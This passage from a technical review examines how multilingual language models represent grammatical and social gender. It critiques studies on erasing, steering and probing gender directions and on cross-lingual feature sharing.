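| German | 1.55 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Italian | 1.79 → 0.58 | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 |
| Polish | 1.85 → 1.34 | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 |
| Spanish | 1.83 → 1.23 | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 |

The career stereotype grew in all five languages. It should have shrunk if it had depended on the same directions as grammatical gender. This is good evidence that the stereotype and grammatical gender are at least partly separable in static embeddings.

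The science results show how grammar can hide a stereotype or create a false one. Before the removal, Polish and Spanish embeddings associated science with women, although psychologists find the opposite association in people from Poland and Spain. The Polish word list for science contains feminine nouns, which are closer to words for women because of their grammar. After the removal, the false association largely disappeared, but the expected one did not appear. The link between men and science was statistically significant only in German.

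Polish and Spanish nouns for things also stayed strongly associated with words for women and men (effect sizes of 1.34 and 1.23). Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan take this to mean that they only partially removed grammatical gender in these languages. The measure may exaggerate what remains, because an effect size divides the difference between two groups by the spread of the scores. If the removal also reduced that spread, a small remaining difference could still produce a large effect size. In a separate check on 2,000 nouns per language, over 90% moved towards neutral.

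### Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew

An edit is harder to interpret without a separate direction for grammatical gender. Kirtane and Anand (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi*, erased a single gender direction from embeddings of these two languages, both of which have grammatical gender. They ranked job titles by similarity to words for men, ranked them again by similarity to words for women, and used the correlation between the two rankings as a score. A score of 100% means the rankings are identical. For titles that have the same form for men and women, erasure improved the score from 86% to 96% in Hindi and from 51% to 61% in Marathi.

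For job titles with two forms, Kirtane and Anand compared the masculine forms with words for men and the feminine forms with words for women. In this comparison, the Marathi score fell from 42.5% to 21.5%. They suspect that full erasure damages words that are gendered by definition, such as "king".

Their remedy is to add the same vector back to every word after the erasure, which raised the score for neutral titles to 99.7% in both languages. But adding the same vector to "king" and "queen" does not restore the difference between them along the gender direction. It also makes all words more alike, which alone could make the two rankings agree.

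*Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* (Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni, 2025) trained a classifier to find the grammatical gender direction, then subtracted it from both the word vectors and the overall gender direction. The overall direction was built from pairs such as "hiya" ("she") and "huwa" ("he"), and a pair was kept only if each word was closer to the job titles of its own gender for at least 75% of occupations. Feminine job titles agree grammatically with "hiya", so this filter may favour the pairs that track grammar most closely, which would make the later subtraction more important and harder to do cleanly.

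In Hebrew, stereotypes may influence how a model analyses grammar. Writers usually leave out the marks that distinguish masculine from feminine verb forms, so the two often look identical. A program that labels each verb's gender then has to infer it from context. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024), which presents such a program, warns that the program may rely on stereotyped gender roles, but does not measure how often it does. Sentences with ambiguous verbs could show whether a model uses social gender to fill in grammatical gender. Static embeddings can't show this, because they give a word the same vector in every sentence.

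### Subtraction in models that read whole sentences

A 2026 experiment extended the subtraction to encoders, models that read a whole sentence at once and represent each word in its context. It used about 6,000 inanimate nouns each from Spanish and French, and four encoders: BETO (Spanish only), CamemBERT (French only), and the multilingual mBERT and XLM-R. The researchers placed each noun in fixed templates and in sentences from Wikipedia, and took its activation from the last layer.

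They compared three ways of finding the grammatical direction. The centroid method subtracts the average masculine noun from the average feminine one, linear discriminant analysis is the method that Zhou and colleagues used, and a support vector classifier looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. After erasing each direction, they calculated two scores:

noun reduction = 1 − (gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things, after ÷ before)

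occupation preservation = gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" ("actress"), after ÷ before

| Method | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 |

The researchers conclude that grammatical gender can be effectively separated from semantic gender bias, and that the centroid method does this best. On average, it removed 93% of the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for things and kept 82% of the difference between actors and actresses.

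The formulas as printed in the paper can't produce these scores. They erase the direction g from an activation h and then measure the result along g again, which always gives zero, since (h − (g·h)g)·g = g·h − g·h when g has length 1. Every method would then score 1 on noun reduction and 0 on occupation preservation. Elsewhere, the paper describes the gap between nouns as a difference along a semantic direction, like Zhou and colleagues' d, which would explain the scores.

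Even on that reading, high preservation is not always good. Part of the difference between "enfermera" and "enfermero" is grammatical, and a perfect method would remove that part. In the earlier two-number example, the nurses score 7 and −5 on d, a gap of 12. Removing grammar perfectly leaves 4 and −2, a gap of 6, so the ideal preservation score would be 0.5. A method that removed nothing would score 1. Linear discriminant analysis probably has the highest preservation score because it removed so little.

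The centroid method's high noun reduction is also close to guaranteed. Erasing the difference between two averages makes them equal along every direction, including the semantic one. The score is below 1 mainly because the researchers tested the method on nouns they had not used to compute the averages. The other two methods find the direction that separates the nouns most reliably, which can leave the averages different along other directions. This may also be why Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, who used a classifier, had to repeat their erasure so many times. The comparison supports using averages to erase grammatical gender, but it is only weak evidence about how the encoders organise gender.

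The preservation score doesn't measure stereotypes either. "Actor" and "actriz" refer to people of different genders, so a difference between them that remains after the erasure shows that referential gender survived. To test social gender, the researchers could have compared "enfermera" with "ingeniera" ("female engineer"). Both words are grammatically feminine and refer to women, so neither grammar nor referential gender could explain why one scored as more female. If "enfermera" scored higher both before and after the erasure, that would suggest the stereotype had survived.

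The researchers also conclude that templates give a cleaner grammatical direction than Wikipedia sentences and beat them in every variant, including those that weight examples to limit contamination from social meaning. Templates removed more of the gap between nouns for things in all six combinations of language and model, by at most 0.016 without weighting and up to 0.097 with it. But on the score that combines reduction and preservation, unweighted Wikipedia sentences did better than unweighted templates in three of the six combinations, including XLM-R in both languages.

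Spanish and French have only masculine and feminine nouns, so the experiment can't show whether the separation depends on having those two genders. Repeating it in Danish, which has common and neuter nouns instead, would help answer that.

### German articles and decoder models

Chatbots run on decoders, which write text by predicting each token from the preceding text. In *GRUFF* (2026), a test of German pronouns, both encoders and decoders almost always matched traditional masculine and feminine pronouns to the noun's gender. This shows that the models encode the nouns' gender, but it does not show whether they store it separately from stereotypes.

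*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) tests whether six models, including the decoders GermanGPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, internally represent grammatical gender as a single variable. German has three genders and four cases but only six forms of the singular "the", so a form such as "der" covers several combinations of gender and case.

They looked for the weights that would have to change for a model to prefer a different article in a given sentence. They used many such sentences to learn one overall change for each switch, such as "der" to "die" between masculine and feminine subjects. During training, they penalised any effect on other combinations of gender and case. They then applied a small amount of each change and measured the probability of every article.

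One change, derived only from feminine nouns, switched the genitive "der" to the accusative "die". If a model represented case and gender separately, this change should not make "die" more likely for masculine subjects, which normally take "der". But in GermanBERT, an encoder, it raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points for feminine genitives and by 0.66 points for masculine subjects. The model seems to have learned something about the word "der" itself as well as the grammar behind it.

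The weights showed a similar pattern. Drechsel and colleagues compared the 1,000 weights that mattered most for each change. Among changes that switch "der" and "die", the most similar pair shared 84% of these weights on average across the six models, compared with 39% in a control group of changes involving different articles. For LLaMA, the figures were 92% and 48%, though its probabilities showed less spillover between unrelated combinations. The evidence from decoders is generally weaker because German articles come before their nouns, and Drechsel and colleagues had to add a component that let the decoders use the rest of the sentence.

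If models attach grammatical gender partly to particular articles, a single direction estimated from nouns will miss some of it. Subtracting that direction could then leave traces of agreement in a gender direction that looks purely semantic, especially in German. This is only a possibility, since the experiment changed weights and did not look for directions in the activations.

Neither German experiment tested whether stereotypes survive the removal of grammatical gender from a decoder. A researcher could test this in Spanish, where "persona" is feminine whoever it refers to. They could erase the difference between the model's average representations of masculine and feminine nouns for things, then have it continue "La persona que cuida a los pacientes se llama" ("The person who looks after the patients is called") and "La persona que repara los motores se llama" ("The person who repairs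 the engines is called"). The agreement is the same in both sentences, so if the model still gave the first person a woman's name more often than the second, the stereotype would have survived. The researcher would also need to check that the model had begun to make mistakes with "el" and "la", since otherwise the erasure might not have removed the grammatical information that the model uses.

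## Do languages with different gender systems share internal features for gender?

A multilingual model could store the gender of Spanish and Russian nouns separately, or it could use the same features for both. Shared features would let a researcher change the model's behavior in many languages with one edit, but they could also let grammatical gender in one language affect output in another. If the feature that makes "mesa" ("table") feminine in Spanish also makes "she" more likely in English, an edit meant to change how the model writes about women could interfere with its choice of Spanish articles.

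There is good evidence that languages share features for gender, but much of it concerns the gender of people. Some of the experiments use only sentences about people with names like Mary or Louis, so they can't show whether the same features also represent the grammatical gender of the word for "table".

### A feature that matters in 15 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of both Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated texts.

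They added up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence and trained a separate probe for each language and property, such as masculine gender. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to the probe's score, using much the same calculation as Veloso and Schütze used for circuits, and kept the 32 most influential features for each probe.

To compare two languages with feature sets A and B, they divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either:

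overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap reached 50% for some properties, meaning two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. The autoencoder has roughly 33,000 features, so two random sets of 32 would rarely share even one. Most features mattered in only a few languages, but a small number mattered in nearly all. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender.

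The paper doesn't name the 15 languages, but exactly 15 of the 23 have grammatical gender beyond pronouns. One of these is Dutch, which, like Danish, has common and neuter nouns. If Dutch is also one of the paper's 15, feature 22860 can't simply track masculine or feminine nouns in Dutch. It might respond to people's gender, or to something that often accompanies gender, such as a singular noun.

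Some of the "gender features" that languages share may actually be features for number. The features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, about three times the average of 13.9% for pairs of properties. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words express both at once. French "il" ("he"), for example, is masculine and singular, and changing either property changes the word. In German, articles and adjectives show gender only in the singular, so a feature that responds to singular forms will often respond to masculine ones as well.

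The autoencoder's training data could also exaggerate the sharing. It learned from 250 million tokens of mostly English text, and English has no gender agreement between articles and nouns. If Llama has a separate direction for Spanish agreement, the autoencoder could easily miss it. The direction would then be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, where the search for influential features could not find it. Replacing Llama's activations with the reconstructions still preserved 93% of its predictive performance in both English and French, 90% in German and 81% in Chinese, on a scale where deleting the activations scores zero. But these figures don't rule out missing features, because a model can predict most French words without any information about gender.

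### Removing the shared features

Brinkmann and colleagues then switched features off and measured how well the probes still worked. They called a feature multilingual if it was among the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama, switching off all the multilingual features reduced the probes' average performance to 61%. Switching off only the quarter shared by the most languages reduced it to 64%. They conclude that the probes rely on features shared by many languages rather than on language-specific ones.

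The second result is more informative, because a feature that only Spanish and Italian share also counts as multilingual. But both figures average over many properties, including number and tense, so they don't show how much gender in particular depends on shared features. They also measure the effect on probes rather than on the model's predictions. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

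### Changing gender in translations

To test the effect on their writing, the models translated between English, French and German while a single gender feature was held at an artificially high value. The test was repeated for number and tense, with Turkish added. An intervention succeeded if the probe gave the new translation a different label, such as feminine instead of masculine. Changing one feature was often enough, but for some properties it often failed. The interventions rarely changed the other properties.

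The sentences for gender came in pairs that differed only in a person's name and the pronoun that followed. In English, a sentence about Sam in a park continued with "he", and the same sentence about Sarah continued with "she". The French pairs used names such as Louis and Charlotte with "il" and "elle", and the German pairs used names such as Lukas and Hannah with "er" and "sie".

All of these examples are about people. French "elle" and German "sie" can also refer to objects whose nouns are feminine, but none of the examples use them that way. Success on these sentences shows that the languages share a feature for referential gender, but not that they share one for the grammatical gender of nouns.

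Some indirect evidence suggests that one feature represents both grammatical and personal gender. The researchers chose this feature from those that influenced their probes, and they trained the French probe on ordinary text, in which many masculine and feminine words describe things rather than people. If the feature both controls English pronouns and tracks French agreement with nouns like "table", then the model does not separate morphology from personal gender in that feature. But a feature that responded only to women could also influence the French probe, because sentences about women contain more feminine words.

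Translating "Hannah is old" and "The table is old" into French would distinguish these explanations. The correct translations are "Hannah est vieille" and "La table est vieille", which use the same feminine adjective. Suppose a researcher sets the feature to masculine. If the feature carries only personal gender, "vieille" should change to "vieux" for Hannah and stay the same for the table. If it also carries grammatical gender, the model might write "Le table est vieux", which is ungrammatical.

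When Brinkmann and colleagues tried the interventions on more natural sentences, they also had to tune the feature's strength separately for each property and language, and some translations still failed or turned into nonsense. So the languages may share a feature that works at different strengths in each, much as Laurent and colleagues found for sentiment.

### Names and pronouns in newer models

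Sparse autoencoders have other weaknesses. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these tools find interpretable features even in untrained models, and that training one twice can produce different features. The researchers instead searched directly for a direction that controls the choice of pronoun.

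Let b be the model's activation on "James lied because" and s its activation on "Mary lied because". For a direction a of length 1, they replaced b with

b + (a·s − a·b)a

This replacement gives James's activation Mary's value along the direction *a* and leaves everything at right angles to *a* unchanged. The researchers adjusted *a* until the replacement made the model predict "she" instead of "he", then used the same direction on sentences in other languages. They tested gender in 13 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2 and the multilingual model tiny-aya.

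Directions from one language affected the pronoun in others significantly more than they affected unrelated words such as "dog" and "give". They also changed the pronoun significantly more than directions for other grammatical constructions did.

Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which were among the 13 languages, have no grammatical gender. Their sentences mark the person's gender with titles or name endings, such as "xiānsheng" ("Mr") in Chinese. If a French direction changes a Chinese pronoun, it must represent something other than noun agreement. Boguraev and colleagues report transfer between languages with different scripts, but their main comparison averages over all languages.

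They could not rule out that the gender direction might just favour "she" and its translations, without representing anything more general about the person. For verb agreement, they tested the equivalent explanation by checking whether a direction found with "is" and "are" also worked for "has" and "have", and it generally did. They could not repeat this test for gender because they found no other pair of gendered words that would work in every language.

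Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar syntax at every position in the sentence, but the researchers measured similarity in overall syntax, not in gender systems. French and Spanish have similar gender systems and are also similar in most other ways, so the result doesn't show that a shared gender system helps.

The amount of training data may matter for gender, although Boguraev and colleagues conclude that it has little effect on sharing across the three constructions they studied. In mGPT, gender transfer was greater both from and to languages with more data (correlations of 0.63 and 0.77). For verb agreement, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.25. These are rough estimates because they come from at most 13 languages.

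*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found a similar pattern for verbs that agree with their subjects. Languages with such verbs shared many attention heads, the components that move information between words, and the shared heads behaved similarly. Languages with little or no agreement for person, such as Chinese, shared much less. If gender works the same way, a model could use the same representation of women and men for Finnish and Spanish, but make little use in Finnish of the components that handle Spanish gender agreement.

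### Predicting the gender of nouns across languages

Schröter and Basirat studied nouns in general, including those for things, so their work bears more directly on grammatical gender. They used the multilingual encoder mBERT and nouns from Arabic, Beja, Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian. For each language and layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict a noun's gender from its activation in a sentence, then tested it on the other languages.

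They measured success as *usable information*, the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about gender for a particular kind of classifier:

I(Yⱼ; Xᵢ) = H(Yⱼ) − H(Yⱼ | Xᵢ)

Here Yⱼ is the gender of nouns in the target language j, and Xᵢ is the activations from the source language i. H(Yⱼ) is the uncertainty about a noun's gender when only the share of each gender is known. H(Yⱼ | Xᵢ) is the average loss of a classifier trained on language i and tested on language j. The loss for each noun is −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave to the correct gender.

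Suppose half of the target language's nouns are masculine and half are feminine, so H(Yⱼ) is 1 bit. The table also assumes that the classifier gives the correct gender the same probability for every noun.

| Probability of the correct gender | Loss in bits | Usable information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | −2.32 |

Schröter and Basirat replaced negative values with zero, so a zero can mean either that the classifier performed at chance or that it assigned high probability to the wrong genders. In the last row, the source language would be very informative about gender, but with the labels reversed.

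Arabic and Italian transferred best to other languages, while Danish transferred poorly. Schröter and Basirat conclude that transfer depends mainly on whether two languages have the same gender categories, and that language family matters less. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026), which erased gender from four encoders, cites this as a reason to be cautious about its own results. Its directions might reflect the masculine and feminine categories that Spanish and French share, rather than grammatical gender in general.

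The sample is poorly suited to separating the effects of shared gender categories from those of language family. Of the seven languages, only Danish and German belong to the same branch of a family, and their gender systems differ, so the study has no closely related pair with the same genders.

### Why Danish was bound to fail

A classifier trained on Italian can output only "masculine" or "feminine". The nouns in the Danish sample are either common (69%) or neuter (31%), so the classifier gets every one wrong, regardless of mBERT's activations. A classifier trained on Danish likewise gets every Italian noun wrong. Danish and German share the neuter label, but German has no common gender. The poor transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether mBERT represents Danish gender differently.

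A fairer test would ignore the names of the genders and check whether the direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns in Italian also separates common from neuter nouns in Danish, regardless of which gender falls on which side. German allows a closer comparison. Danish common gender comes from an older masculine and feminine, so grouping German masculine and feminine nouns together would give German the same two categories as Danish. Related words such as "Haus" and "hus" ("house") could make transfer look better than it is, so the researcher would have to leave them out.

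Differences in gender categories may also have distorted the successful results. Training on Italian nouns provided more information about German gender than training on German nouns did, even though 22% of the German nouns are neuter and Italian has no neuter nouns. The weighting of the loss may explain this. Schröter and Basirat weighted it by how common each gender is in the source language, so German neuter nouns would get a weight of zero when the source is Italian.

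The classifier would then be scored on German masculine and feminine nouns alone, while H(Yⱼ), at 1.54 bits, would still cover all three genders. Guessing randomly between masculine and feminine gives a loss of 1 bit, so a classifier that did this would still seem to provide 0.54 bits of information about German gender. If this explanation is right, the same mismatch would also inflate measured transfer from Arabic and Italian to Greek and Russian.

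Transfer between Arabic and Italian would not have this problem, because both languages have only masculine and feminine nouns. Arabic transferred better to Italian than to any other language. The two languages come from different families and use different scripts, so this is the study's best evidence for a shared representation. Arabic also transferred fairly well to Beja, a language of northeastern Africa that mBERT was not trained on, but the Beja test set had only about 55 nouns, and some may be loanwords from Arabic.

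### Do the upper layers show that meaning matters?

Usable information rose through mBERT's layers, peaked between layers 9 and 11 of 12, and fell slightly at the end. The upper half of the layers did significantly better than the lower half, within and between languages. Earlier research had linked lower layers to the form of words and higher layers to their meaning. Schröter and Basirat therefore conclude that abstract features of meaning drive gender, and that languages largely share these features.

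Agreement could produce the same pattern. In "la mela" ("the apple"), the article shows that the noun is feminine, and mBERT can pass that information from "la" to "mela". Before the first layer, the representation of "mela" contains only the word itself, so information from the article can appear only later. A classifier trained on Arabic could use this information if mBERT represents feminine agreement similarly in Arabic and Italian. The two languages would then share a representation of agreement, but not a principle that connects gender with meaning.

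The Danish results fit this explanation. Danish gender has little to do with meaning, yet within individual languages, mBERT's activations contained more usable information about gender for Danish than for German, Greek or Russian. Danish articles like "en" and "et" give clues to a noun's gender, as do endings such as "-en" in "bilen" ("the car").

*An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings* (Veeman and Basirat, 2020) also found evidence against the semantic explanation. When Veeman and Basirat compared layers of a different context-sensitive model, adding information about meaning made a gender classifier worse. They then removed form and agreement clues from a training text and found that both were essential sources of information about gender.

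In Italian, replacing "la" or "il" ("the") with "ogni" ("every") removes agreement while keeping the rest of the sentence, because "ogni" has the same form for both genders. Some noun endings are also the same for both genders, as in "ogni notte" ("every night", feminine) and "ogni ponte" ("every bridge", masculine). If a classifier trained on Arabic could predict the gender of these nouns only after "la" or "il", it would be relying on agreement.

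### Shared meanings without shared features

Williams, Blasi and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* that the gender of inanimate nouns correlates with their meaning in 18 languages. A model could reflect this correlation without sharing features for gender across languages. If two languages put most nouns for fruit in the same gender, a classifier like the one in Mihaylov and Shtedritski's adjective experiment could succeed using only a shared representation of fruit.

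*Cross-lingual Embeddings Reveal Universal and Lineage-Specific Patterns in Grammatical Gender Assignment* (Veeman, Berdicevskis and colleagues, 2020) used static embeddings of 24 languages that other researchers had aligned so that translations lie close together. A classifier trained on nouns in one language predicted the gender of nouns in another. For Indo-European languages, its advantage over chance shrank by about 5 percentage points for every 1,000 years since the two languages had a common ancestor.

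Danish, Dutch and Swedish again transferred badly to the other languages, and Veeman and colleagues recognised that the mismatch in gender categories was responsible. They ran a separate analysis of language pairs with the same gender system. Distance between the languages still reduced transfer, which suggests that family relationships matter more than Schröter and Basirat's small sample could show.

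Veeman and colleagues checked whether the transfer depended on words for women and men by training classifiers on Arabic and Hebrew and testing them on nouns for things in five Slavic languages. The classifiers did significantly better than chance in eight of the ten language pairs, and the researchers conclude that some principles of gender assignment go beyond biological sex.

Their chance baseline may have been too low, because it assumes a classifier that guesses each gender as often as it occurs in the source language. Suppose 60% of nouns are masculine and 40% feminine in both languages. Guessing in those proportions would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but always answering "masculine" would be right 60% of the time. With thousands of test nouns, even a much smaller advantage would be statistically significant, so the eight successes could partly reflect a bias toward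 one gender. Veeman and colleagues also note that their embeddings contain both the form and the meaning of words, so they can't tell which one produced the results.

### Neurons, features and the size of the model

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) tested whether multilingual encoders use the same individual neurons for grammar across languages. They studied mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R on text in 43 languages. For each language and grammatical category, they found the 50 neurons in the last layer that best predicted the category. They put all forms of a word in either the training or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by memorising words.

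On average, two languages shared about 20% of these neurons, or 10 out of 50. Two random sets of 50 from mBERT's 768 neurons would share about three. The table shows the proportion of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant.

| Category | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large | Language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 15% | 32% | 19% | 378 |
| Number | 40% | 51% | 74% | 666 |

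Languages shared neurons for number much more often than for gender. This may be partly because nearly all languages that mark number distinguish singular from plural, while their gender categories vary. Stańczak and colleagues found that overlap was generally lower for categories with more possible values, though number was an exception. Languages in the same branch of a language family also shared neurons more often.

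Languages could share a representation of gender even if the neurons identified for each language overlap little. A model can spread one direction over hundreds of neurons, many of which carry similar information, and the search could pick different neurons from that group for each language. Autoencoder features avoid some of this problem, which may be one reason Brinkmann and colleagues found more overlap.

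Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, also used features instead of neurons. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the parts of the circuit they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified circuits. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The "synonym" features needed about four times their normal strength for this to work, and this threshold was similar across the languages.

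The study didn't test gender, but the circuits it found suggest how a model could share a word's meaning across languages and handle each language's grammar separately. Shared features in the middle layers represented largeness, and language-specific features near the output turned it into "large", "grand" or a Chinese word. French has a feminine form, "grande", and a model could choose between the two French forms in those later features. If so, the middle layer that Brinkmann and colleagues examined might contain few of the features that handle French agreement.

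Findings differ on whether larger models share more features across languages. Anthropic reports that shared circuitry increases with scale, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between translations than a smaller model did. The larger XLM-R had fewer language pairs with significant overlap for gender than the smaller one, but more for number. Boguraev and colleagues found no overall effect of size, though differences between languages reduced the transfer of gender somewhat more in larger models, at least at the verb. The Anthropic comparison covers all kinds of features, most of them unrelated to grammar, so a larger model could share more concepts across languages and still handle gender agreement separately in each one.

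## Why can gender be read across languages but not erased across them?

If languages share features for gender, as Brinkmann and colleagues found, removing gender with French data should also remove it from a model's representations of English. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, tested this on mBERT. A probe trained on French could distinguish women from men in English almost perfectly, but erasing gender with French data left English gender nearly as easy to read as before.

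### Biographies in three languages

The experiment used short online biographies, 255,682 in English, 42,773 in French and 46,931 in Spanish. Each describes someone in the third person and names their profession. The French and Spanish biographies follow *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020), which labels a person's gender from pronouns such as "he" and "she".

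Gonen and colleagues averaged the last-layer activations of all the tokens in each biography to get one vector per person. They trained a logistic regression probe in each language and applied it unchanged to the other two. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of always guessing "man", the more common label in all three languages.

| Biographies | Always "man" | English probe | French probe | Spanish probe |
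|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| French | 71.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Spanish | 72.6% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

No probe lost more than three points compared with the one trained in the target language.

### Erasing gender round by round

For the erasure, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed for English. It works as follows:

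1. Train a linear classifier to tell women from men. Its weights give a direction w₁.
2. Remove every activation's component along w₁, so that this classifier no longer has anything to use.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations. Its direction w₂ picks up information about gender that the first one missed.
4. Remove that component too, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

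Each direction is at right angles to the earlier ones. If they all have length 1, the activation h after n rounds is

h′ = h − (w₁·h)w₁ − (w₂·h)w₂ − … − (wₙ·h)wₙ

The method is named after a classifier's nullspace, the set of activations with no component along the classifier's direction. It only prevents linear probes from recovering gender. Ravfogel and colleagues found that after 35 rounds on static English word embeddings, a linear classifier did no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about newer linear methods.

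Gonen and colleagues ran 100 rounds in each language, applied each erasure to all three languages, and measured how well a probe could then predict gender.

| Biographies | Before | English erasure | French erasure | Spanish erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% |

In its own language, erasure reduced the probe to guessing. In the other two, it removed at most about three points.

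### Why reading needs less sharing than erasure

Gonen and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing the directions that INLP found in each language. The first English and French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.777, the second pair 0.597, and the third 0.453. Across all pairs of the 100 English and 100 French directions, the average absolute cosine similarity was only 0.037. They conclude that languages share the few directions that matter most for gender, but that each language also has its own.

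The result of a second test was consistent with this. The English activations were reduced to the part that lay in the English gender directions, and the French gender directions were then removed from that part. This lowered the remaining variance more than removing random directions did, but not to zero.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first tracks a person's gender in both languages, the second only in English and the third only in French.

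| Biography | Activation | Score from the English probe | After English erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, woman | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| English, man | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| French, woman | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| French, man | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | (0, 0, −1) |

The English probe adds the first two coordinates. It gives French biographies weaker scores than English ones, but the sign is always right, so its accuracy is 100% in both languages. English erasure sets the first two coordinates to zero. This removes all information about gender from the English biographies, but a new French probe can still reach 100% accuracy by using the third coordinate. Erasure therefore works across languages only if the second language has no gender coordinate of its own, even though one shared coordinate is enough for reading.

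### Steering should transfer better than erasure

Suppose the model's later layers add the first and third coordinates to get a score, and the model writes French "elle" ("she") if the score is positive and "il" ("he") if it is negative. The French woman's activation initially scores 2. English erasure lowers the score to 1, so the model still writes "elle". Steering with the English direction (1, 1, 0) at a strength of −3 changes her activation to (−2, −3, 1), which scores −1, so the model writes "il".

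Erasure can only reduce the shared coordinate to zero, but steering can push it far enough in the other direction to outweigh the private one. *MidSteer* (2026) treats erasure as a form of steering and proves that, for suitably standardised activations, this form is a special case of LEACE, one of the erasure methods that Holstege and colleagues tested.

With the stronger push, the second coordinate is −3, although it is normally zero in French biographies. If that coordinate means something else in French, steering could damage the text in ways unrelated to gender. The same steering moves the score for a woman's English biography from 2 to −4, twice the change in French. Steering should therefore transfer, but more weakly and with more side effects.

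Results for other concepts mostly fit this pattern. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) steered models towards metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm with directions from other languages. The share of outputs with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4% on average, with increases in 23 of 24 combinations of model and target language. In English, Spanish and German, directions from another language often worked as well as directions from the same language, but in Bengali they always did worse. For gender, Boguraev and colleagues changed pronouns with directions from other languages, though directions from the same language had a larger effect.

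These studies don't test the prediction fully, because they did not also try to erase the same concept across languages.

### A hundred directions or one?

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) gives reason to doubt Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender in word embeddings spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiments but removed only one direction, the difference between the average masculine and the average feminine word. This was as effective against linear classifiers as the 10 to 15 rounds that INLP needed. INLP did better on some other measures, such as association tests for bias, but they could match it by removing random directions after the first one.

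*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can extract nothing useful about a concept exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. With only two classes, women and men, removing a single direction is enough to make the averages equal.

Most of the 100 directions in each language may have little to do with gender. Two random directions in mBERT's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029, so the 0.037 that Gonen and colleagues report is only slightly above chance. The cosines for the first three pairs are far above chance. The evidence for a few shared directions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for dozens of language-specific ones.

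Erasure can fail across languages even if each has only one gender direction. If the difference between women and men points along one line in English and another in French, and the cosine between the lines is c, then erasing the English line leaves this fraction of the French difference:

√(1 − c²)

In the three-coordinate example, the differences are (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), so their cosine c is 0.5 and 87% of the French difference remains. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found cosines of about 0.8 between languages for directions that represent topics, in four models with 27 billion parameters or more. At 0.8, erasing a topic in one language would leave 60% of the difference in another. Even at 0.97, 24% would remain, and a new probe can weight that remainder heavily if little else varies along it. A probe can transfer well at any of these values, but complete erasure requires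 a cosine of exactly 1.

The two explanations differ in how much a developer would have to remove to erase gender from a model that covers 50 languages. If every language has dozens of gender directions of its own, the developer might have to remove thousands, more than many models have dimensions. If each language has one gender direction at a slightly different angle, removing 50 would be enough, though the developer would still need labelled text in every language.

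### What the biographies measure

The biographies are about people, so the experiment concerns referential gender. It does not show whether the directions also separate masculine from feminine nouns for objects.

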